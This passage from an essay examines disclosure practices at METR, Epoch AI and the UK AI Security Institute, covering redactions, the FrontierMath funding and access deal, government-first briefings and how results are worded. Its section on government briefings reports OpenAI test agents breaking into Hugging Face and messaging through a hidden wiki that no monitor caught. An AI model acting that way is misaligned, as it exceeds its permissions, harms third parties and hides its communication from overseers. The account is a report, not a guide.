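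Anthropic also limited what METR could learn before METR wrote anything. METR received internal test scores, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and figures on how much code the company produced, and it held about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive even for METR. METR could disclose that these limits existed.

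The public still learned several things that Anthropic would normally have kept secret. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its calculation included models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, these appeared as "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4", with the months when Anthropic finished training them. METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally.

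As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR's estimate of acceleration was higher than Anthropic's earlier one because it included data from unreleased models. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who estimates progress from public models alone may therefore be working with old data, and can't tell how old it is.

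Other conclusions are much harder to check. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. It may be the most important claim in the report for forecasters, because it concerns whether the acceleration can continue. METR wasn't confident in it, and had changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

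METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. This uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful. If the evidence clearly supported one conclusion, a trustworthy reader could report it. When several interpretations are plausible, other experts might notice something METR missed, but only if they can see the evidence.

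Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that, on balance, Anthropic had made the right decision.

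The roadmap argument is stronger here than for most trend research. A competitor can learn little about how to train a better model from Epoch's growth rates, but could directly use an account of which methods doubled Anthropic's pace. Christiano's case for openness was mostly about what models can do. But the commercial argument would justify removing the same passages, and Anthropic had a strong reason to protect its lead because it was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell how much it would have removed if safety had been the only consideration.

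METR could ask the company to give a reason for each redaction, then publish the number made for each reason. A passage that would help competitors but wouldn't make AI more dangerous might then go to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also suggested that Congress should want to see the full version and could subpoena it.

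### Evaluators inside Anthropic

While METR was working on this assessment, AI companies were negotiating a closer arrangement with outside evaluators. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

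Anthropic announced its own terms the next day. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

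CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may remove. The longer CNA report describes nearly the same categories as off limits to METR's staff, so the right to redact may mainly be a safeguard in case they come across such material anyway.

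These terms look hard to reconcile with the heavily redacted report that METR published three weeks later. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it. So Anthropic didn't break its October promise in November, but it hasn't yet shown how it will keep that promise on a subject this sensitive. Much of the evidence METR examined, such as staff surveys, spending on AI agents and trends in training efficiency, doesn't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If METR's embedded staff write about the same subject, Anthropic will have to publish far more of this evidence, rely on a category for removal that press reports haven't mentioned, or interpret "architecture" very broadly.

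Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only organization in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information, can publish without approval, and can publicly challenge redactions, as METR can.

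A new evaluator therefore starts under roughly the same restrictions that METR no longer faces. There is a case for this, since a company can't easily tell in advance whether an unfamiliar organization will handle secrets well. But an evaluator that wants the company to loosen those restrictions has a reason to be agreeable in its first reports, while the company can still block their publication.

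UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two arrangements are more alike in office space than in the balance of power. Bank inspectors work for a government agency that the bank can't replace, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set the tiers itself. METR takes no payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, but it would still lose its access if the relationship broke down.

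METR's right to object in public may be less useful in practice than it appears. In the spring pilot, METR contested few redactions to protect its relationships with the companies, and the six METR employees with desks at Anthropic have more access to lose. METR could publish running counts of the redactions Anthropic requests, those METR disputes, and those Anthropic then withdraws, without revealing the withheld information.

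## Funding and access agreements that readers were not told about

METR tells readers that AI companies can remove facts from its reports. In 2024 Epoch agreed not to publicly mention OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and could see most of the answers. The public learned this in stages, the last of which came after OpenAI had announced a record score.

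### How the agreement became public

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* is Epoch AI's own account of the deal. Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI ahead of the November announcement, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's December 20 announcement of its o3 model.

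That day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch also released a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions hadn't mentioned the company. Epoch still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

In a January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor writing as Meemi said that many contractors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked them to sign nondisclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of email and online editors so that the questions would stay confidential. Meemi believed that most of them expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private and to run every test itself. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for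 waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported Carina Hong's claim that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, apologized in a reply to Meemi. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, but not systematically, and it hadn't named the lab. Besiroglu thought Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

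Epoch AI later conceded that the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it didn't name OpenAI. The agreement therefore doesn't explain why many contributors were told nothing at all. Epoch also says that it didn't clarify the terms on ownership and access after December 20, but it doesn't blame the agreement for this or give another reason.

### What OpenAI could see

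OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 250 of the 300 problems. It was to receive only the statements for the other 50, the holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the full set and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

Epoch's staff gave conflicting accounts of the holdout set that January. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed and said OpenAI had not seen it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that the team was still developing it. He believed o3's 25% score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. About five days later, Epoch officially stated that it was still finalizing the set and that OpenAI would see the problem statements. Epoch therefore had no finished holdout set to test o3 with when OpenAI announced the result.

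The economist Paul Romer thought the final arrangement defeated the purpose. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued for testing the model on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, which was close to what Glazer had promised.

Hiding only the solutions prevents the most likely accident, in which the answers end up in a model's training data, but it wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take several days. Even at three days each, all 50 would take 150 days of expert work, which a large AI company could easily afford. However, Epoch could never have kept the problem statements secret for long, because it has to send them to OpenAI's servers to test a model that runs there. Romer's objection therefore matters most for the first test of a new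 set.

The holdout set is also small. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 250 shared problems and the 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

The scores would often differ by several points through luck alone. If the two sets are equally hard, only a gap of more than about 13 points would be good evidence that access to the answers had helped.

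Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI said it hadn't used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Several readers wanted the agreement in writing. One of the benchmark's contributors doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept to it.

Readers also worried about a use that a ban on training doesn't cover. A company that holds a difficult benchmark can run it on many small models and unfinished versions, and keep whichever design changes raise the score. If Epoch ran all the tests, the company would get only one score for each finished model, which is much less useful for research. Another reader accepted this argument but still thought FrontierMath was probably good for the world, because the benefit of informing people about AI progress outweighed the harm of speeding it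 up.

### Why this differs from withholding a dangerous finding

When Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's access, it led readers to trust a published number more than they should have, whereas withholding a dangerous finding leaves readers knowing less about AI than they could. *Ars Technica* had reported in November that the problems remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Anyone who remembered that in December would have assumed the 25% score was on problems OpenAI had never seen.

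Access matters most when a result is surprising. Suppose a reader thinks there was only a 5% chance that a new model would honestly jump from 2% to 25%, and that leaked answers would make such a jump certain. If *c* is the chance, before the result, that answers leaked into training, the chance afterwards is

*c* ÷ (*c* + 0.05 × (1 − *c*))

A reader who believes the company has no access might put *c* at 0.1%, which gives about 2%. A reader who knows about the access, and trusts OpenAI fairly well, might put *c* at 2%, which gives about 29%. These inputs are invented, and someone who had expected a large jump would be much less suspicious. But a modest change in *c* can make a nearly certain result doubtful, and in December readers didn't know about the access that would have justified that change.

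Epoch could have named its sponsor and described the access terms without revealing any test problems, so the secrecy didn't protect the benchmark either. An objection procedure like the one Sevilla described in 2022 might not have caught the omission, because it is for judging whether publishing a piece would do harm, and here the harm came from leaving a fact out.

Contributors had a separate complaint, because the missing information might have affected their decision to take part. Some readers thought mathematicians had joined believing they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, and wouldn't have wanted to give a developer a target to optimize. One commenter objected only to the concealment, not to the money or OpenAI's access, and predicted that people would trust Epoch less. The academic literature shows some sign of this distrust. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of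 mathematical reasoning in language models, calls the o3 result "somewhat controversial" and cites OpenAI's funding and access as the reason.

### Whether Epoch kept its promises

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to make information about industry funding and data access available to all future contributors before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly without being asked. It also revealed that OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems.

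Epoch has largely kept the part of the promise that concerned public disclosure. It disclosed the commission months before the harder Tier 4 set, dated July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset, and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement. The page for the corrected 2026 set repeats the disclosure.

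The short notices are still vague. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* states only that OpenAI "supported" the project, which is close to the uninformative wording used in December 2024. The phrase "a subset" is accurate but doesn't indicate how large the subset is. Under the original terms, it meant the solutions to five-sixths of the 300 problems. Epoch could give the fraction in the same sentence.

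Whether Epoch kept its promise to contributors is harder to check. By the time Tier 4 came out, a mathematician who searched for the benchmark could easily have found OpenAI's role. But Epoch's earlier failure was in what it told contributors directly, and it doesn't appear to have published what it told them for Tier 4.

Restricting access to the problems may also have delayed the discovery of errors in them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June 12 update, about 19 months after the first release, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338, including 43 in Tier 4. Epoch had good reasons to keep the problems private, but needing OpenAI's written permission made it even harder to bring in outside checkers.

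Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI. The entry has no description, so it's unclear whether the audit was part of the June correction. If it was, a company whose models Epoch scores on the benchmark also paid for work on the answer key. That could be proper, since OpenAI owns most of the problems and benefits from accurate ones, but Epoch should explain the arrangement more fully than it does in its client list.

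The errors could help settle the old question about training. A model that has memorized the key will reproduce its wrong answers, which a model that solves the problems correctly usually won't give. Epoch could compare how often each company's earlier models gave those answers, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

Epoch has also tested a system from one of OpenAI's competitors, with much stronger safeguards against developers seeing the answers. Google's paper *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how Epoch tested the company's research system on Tier 4 by typing in the problems and collecting the answers itself. The developers couldn't see the problems or watch the system work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, but readers still need to know that Google set no limit on the number of model calls, unlike in most FrontierMath tests.

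A later benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids the question of leaked solutions because its problems have no known solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve them, and that a computer can verify a solution. Epoch discloses that Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot and that OpenAI engaged Epoch in 2026 for work on a "verifier", presumably the software that checks proposed solutions. Epoch doesn't say in the listing whether OpenAI can run the verifier itself. If it can, OpenAI could test many more attempts than its competitors, which would bring back some of the old imbalance.

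### Present rules on money and access

Epoch AI's published client list also includes Anthropic and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch gives amounts for most donations but not for client work, so readers can't tell how much it earns from OpenAI. One LessWrong reader used job advertisements and the fees Epoch offered for problems to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make.

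Epoch's $30,000 threshold for listing engagements is also poorly suited to disclosing access, because a company could learn a great deal from a cheaper project that let it see test problems. Epoch's pledge to disclose data access agreements would still cover that project, but a reader who relied on the list would miss it.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to pay off in the situations where its work matters most. That makes sense as a hedge, since rapid AI progress would increase both the demand for Epoch's research and the money to pay for it. But Epoch also publishes growth figures that investors read, and on that page it doesn't give the names or size of its holdings, which a reader of an optimistic chart may reasonably want to know.

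METR is stricter and accepts no money from AI companies. It also labels each evaluation report as either a partnership or done without company involvement, and it promises to disclose in its risk assessments any conflicts of interest it couldn't remove. These disclosures appear alongside the results, where FrontierMath's readers would have needed them.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She openly listed this as a conflicting incentive, along with free access to models, and attributed it to the pressure of competing with AI companies for researchers whose pay was rising fast. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from AI company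 employees entirely, including any made at their direction.

METR may have found the stricter rule easier to follow as other donations grew. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million, less than a quarter of the commitments that METR reported in August 2026. Donors also include foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income. METR's funding overview doesn't give amounts for each donor, and its confidentiality policy extends to funding. The policy may be meant to protect donors' privacy or unfinished negotiations, but it means that METR must sometimes choose between confidentiality and disclosure about funding, the same subject that got Epoch into trouble.

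Free model credits are the main remaining benefit that METR gets from the companies it evaluates. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more than one report. It could show how much the credits matter by publishing the yearly value of each company's contribution.

Some evaluators think refusing payment is a mistake. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger, established industries. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, asks for market rates and keeps staff with relevant financial interests out of the work. Payment would let evaluators grow without relying on a few donors, and charities would no longer subsidize safety testing for wealthy companies. The drawback is that a company can hire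 a more lenient evaluator next time. METR faces a weaker version of this problem because it doesn't charge fees, though a company can still withdraw its access.

The AI Futures Project doesn't name its major individual donor, so readers can't rule out that the donor has a large stake in an AI company. AI Impacts' description of its work lists no funders, though the organization may name them elsewhere.

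Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch is easy to trace. Its grants make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount, and a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for nearly half of its total. A smaller grant of $70,000 in March 2025 was for improving FrontierMath. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though its list ends with "many others". Coefficient Giving doesn't name all of its own contributors either, so readers can't always tell whose money it is passing on.

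## Telling governments before the public

When a finding could help people prepare for a danger but might also help someone cause it, an organization can tell a government first. Officials then have time to act, and the public gets the finding later, in less detail, or not at all. There is little public evidence that METR, the AI Futures Project or Epoch AI works this way. The clearest example is a British government body that tested AI models for two years before publishing an overview of the results.

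### The responsible reporting proposal

Anyone who designs such an arrangement has to decide who hears the finding, on what terms, how long they have it before the public does, and what triggers publication. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) answers the first two questions in some detail. It was written for AI developers, not forecasters, and three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. It sorts information into three categories.

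| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Upcoming training runs, computing power, training methods | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security rules and cases where they failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

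Safeguards and commercial advantages overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is both, so it's unclear whether to tell competitors about it.

A government body that receives reports should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, use legal authority to respond, and act impartially. Kolt and colleagues conceded that governments would have to build up all of these abilities. Reports to developers and outside experts could leave out the company's name, but a government body with these abilities would receive it. A company could also report to some agencies and not others. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

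The proposal mentions two possible times for reporting, a set number of days before a model's release or whenever a model crosses some threshold of ability or risk, but leaves the choice open. It also sets no date or event for telling the general public, so a company could follow it and never publish.

METR would need to add both rules to use the design. It could, for example, share a result with an agency, wait 30 days, and then publish unless the agency gave a written reason for a short extension. If METR instead had to wait for the agency's consent, the agency would have an approval right much like the one METR persuaded companies to give up.

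METR also can't freely share many of its findings with a government first, because AI companies decide which of their nonpublic facts it may disclose. The companies in the spring 2026 pilot received a courtesy draft, but METR's account of the process doesn't appear to mention a similar step for government officials.

### What METR has told officials

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior, according to beSpacific's repost of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR published the report on August 26, and it ran to 91 pages, according to Platformer.

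Some officials had already heard about the break-in through OpenAI. Henrys reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, but did not say whether the briefing came before the company's announcement. Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement.

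Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee that later held a hearing on the incident, does not seem to have had any special access. He wrote to OpenAI on September 9 and complained that it had "redacted many important details" from its public report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes him as saying that he was relying on the limited information that OpenAI had disclosed and had let its "partner auditors" investigate. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that he sent the company 16 detailed questions and a demand for records, with a deadline of October 1.

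Cotra was also due to speak at a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, three weeks after METR's report. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* appeared before the briefing, so it doesn't record what she told them. Senators may have heard opinions that she hadn't published, but METR's confidentiality rules would presumably have stopped her from sharing facts that OpenAI had redacted.

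METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in public on September 30. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The last two figures match those METR had published five weeks earlier. That same day, METR posted his full written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Senate committees usually ask for written statements in advance, so members may have read his slightly before the public did, but they had no meaningful lead on the main findings.

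METR has standing relationships with several government bodies, but its list of partnerships doesn't give the terms, so readers can't tell from it whether officials see results before the public. METR is partnering with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It also belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force.

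METR can help a government without giving it any findings. It released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, for others to use, including "at least one government unit", according to METR. An agency with its own access to models could use Hawk to produce its own results. METR has also advised several American agencies by commenting on their draft rules and plans. It lists these comments publicly, from a response on AI accountability in June 2023 to suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan in March 2025.

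METR doesn't appear to have said whether any government learned its time-horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in the weeks before the public did.

### The AI Futures Project and Epoch AI

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified at the same hearing as Painter. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Anyone watching heard the forecast at the same time as the senators. He also called for much more transparency from AI companies. He told the senators that there had been several "rogue swarms" at OpenAI, but that the company had let METR investigate only one.

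Some people in policy probably got an early look at the thinking behind *AI 2027* through its tabletop exercises, as expert readers did through drafts. It is unclear how many participants were serving officials, or whether the organizers showed them any forecasts. The participants may have given the project as much information as they received.

Epoch's stated rules come closer to government-first disclosure, because their exception for sensitive government consulting could allow a government to receive work that the public never sees. It is unclear whether Epoch shared unpublished findings when it advised the British government and the European AI Office, or only explained published ones. Epoch could clarify this by marking each government project on its client list as published, due for publication, or confidential, without describing the contents.

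### The UK's *Frontier AI Trends Report*

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, shared its test results mostly in private before publishing an overview. It began testing leading models that November and had tested more than 30 by late 2025. Until then it had shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the overview because it thought AI was advancing fast enough to change people's lives and the public needed evidence to deal with this. AISI's findings also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 18, 2025).

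Some of the findings were old when the overview came out. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on its open-ended biology questions, so the government knew about that result one to two years before the overview's publication. AISI had published separate studies in the meantime, including one on whether models could copy themselves across the internet, so the public already had some information.

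A delay matters more when the thing being measured is changing quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of cyber tasks a model can complete was doubling at least every eight months. If a measure doubles every *d* months, then after *L* months the current value is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the one in the government's files. The table also shows a four-month doubling time, which is closer to recent estimates for METR's time horizon.

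| Months before publication | Current value relative to the old result, doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 8 times | 64 times |

Telling governments a month or so before the public does the public little harm, but a result held back for two years is mostly of historical interest by the time it is published. Readers who have the earlier results can extrapolate from them, which reduces the harm of a delay as long as the trend holds. A delay harms readers most when the new result breaks the trend, and a government is also most likely to want to keep that kind of result to itself.

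AISI delayed the data and also made it less detailed. It combined its results into broad trends, mostly showing the best score that any model had achieved so far, and did not label models or companies. Companies had given it access to some models before release or with different safeguards from the public version. It also withheld its methods for the most dangerous tests, to prevent misuse.

The anonymity may be fairly weak. AISI plotted models by the date of their first release, so a reader could compare a sudden jump on a chart with public release dates and guess which model caused it. Kolt and colleagues had warned that people can sometimes identify a company from the tests themselves.

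Still, without the names, readers miss information they could use. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much more work than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer dangerous biology questions, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Basic tricks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. A school or hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which ones, but AISI told only the government and, presumably, the companies concerned.

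By July 2026, the AI Security Institute had relaxed this anonymity and was naming models in a comparison of their cyber abilities. The comparison found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI, in turn, used METR's published data to estimate how far open models trailed closed ones. It also used Epoch's estimates of the computing power behind models whose developers had not disclosed it. Because METR and Epoch had published their work, a government could use it without a private briefing.

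### Arguments for and against a head start

Telling governments first makes the most sense when a danger is specific and someone can fix it. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or expect a new ability and when malicious people can use it. If officials learn in March that a model due out in May can break into a common type of software, they can have the software patched before attackers get the model. Publishing the same details in March could help the attackers. Warner made a related argument after the Hugging Face break-in, when he called for government agencies to have "visibility throughout the process" of testing. He had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release.

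The argument for telling governments first is much weaker for ordinary trend research. Nobody can learn how to attack anything from a growth rate in computing power, and officials can rarely do much about it in a few weeks. Publishing the rate also lets officials at every agency read it, including those a private briefing would miss.

Even when the danger is specific, the government has to be able to respond to it. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of Congress proposed a law to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down an out-of-control model, which suggests they thought the department lacked clear authority to do so.

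Many of the people who need the warning don't work for a government. Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos told the September hearing about an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks. A secret briefing in Washington would help these utilities only if officials quickly passed on the practical advice.

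Access is unequal within governments too. Hawley's letter shows that a company can brief the White House without telling the legislators who are supposed to oversee it. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that policymakers didn't know how many incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them publicly. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter wanted both companies and the federal government to tell the public more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. That position is hard to reconcile with a general policy of telling governments first.

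Secrecy also removes outside checks. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki to communicate without permission, and The Next Web reports that no monitoring system noticed. Two outside researchers found the messages by searching the internet. A duty to report incidents to a government would not have revealed this one until someone at OpenAI noticed it. Forecasts need outside readers as well. If the AI Futures Project had given its 2025 timelines model only to officials, those officials would have received the same flawed curve without titotal's critique.

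A final risk is that one state will use the head start to its own advantage. At the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that if the United States paused AI development, China would not. An official who shares that view and hears privately of a sudden advance may push the company to go faster. After a public announcement, other people could at least argue for caution. Arrangements with a single government are also fragile. Kolt and colleagues pointed to President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report on their most powerful models, as an early step toward their proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Telling several governments at once would reduce both problems, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

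## Wording a result that is likely to be misread

Officials at a private briefing can ask what a number means, but most other people see only a headline or a reposted chart. Whoever words that headline or chart decides much of what they learn, even when the full paper is public. METR has explained its wording choices in unusual detail, using its trial of AI tools for software developers as the example.

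### The developer trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that they had already worked on for five years on average. The developers submitted 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After each forecast, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

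Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

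The trial found that AI slowed these developers down and that nearly everyone misjudged its effect. The second finding is more robust. If the true slowdown were 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, AI would have had little effect on the developers' speed, but their later estimate would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. Many of the supported reasons were specific to the study's setting.

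### Choosing between two titles

In August 2025, METR described how it had worded the main chart. Staff expected people to share the chart without the paper. They considered reusing the paper's neutral title, but thought viewers would then draw their own conclusions while knowing less about the study than METR did.

One possible headline was "Developers Overestimate Speedup". This finding had stronger evidence than the slowdown, and staff thought it more likely to hold in other settings. They suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other ways of working or to future models. Many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly and that society was unprepared, so they had reason to worry about a headline that might lead people to dismiss AI.

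The other option was "AI Slows Down Developers". Staff trusted their measurement and felt that "overestimate" understated it. A developer who expects to save 24% of the time and saves 5% has also overestimated the speedup, so people who saw the first title might never have learned that the tasks took longer. The slowdown was in some tension with METR's time-horizon research, and staff saw that as a reason to state it plainly. They chose the second title and added context to it and the subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

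I think that was the right choice, because the case for the softer title depended partly on METR's existing beliefs about AI, and the trial was evidence about those beliefs. If METR was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have helped hide the mistake.

METR describes a general trade-off. An organization can steer readers toward the conclusion it believes is correct, which works only if it is right, or it can present only the data and let rushed readers misunderstand them. Suppose 40% of readers would misread the bare data, but all readers would accept the organization's interpretation if it offered one. If that interpretation has probability *q* of being correct, steering misleads an average of 1 − *q* of readers, which is below 40% only if *q* is above 60%. These averages leave out another disadvantage of steering. People who misread bare data may do so in different ways and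 correct each other, but people whom an organization steers wrongly all make the same mistake, which its own staff are unlikely to notice.

METR tries to describe its results as accurately as it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. It avoids seeking clicks in ways that would reduce readers' understanding, and it generally prioritizes accuracy and rigor over influence. It also wants its research to convince informed skeptics, and it avoids designing tests mainly to provoke strong emotions.

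### The second experiment

METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up trial, begun in August 2025, had problems. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

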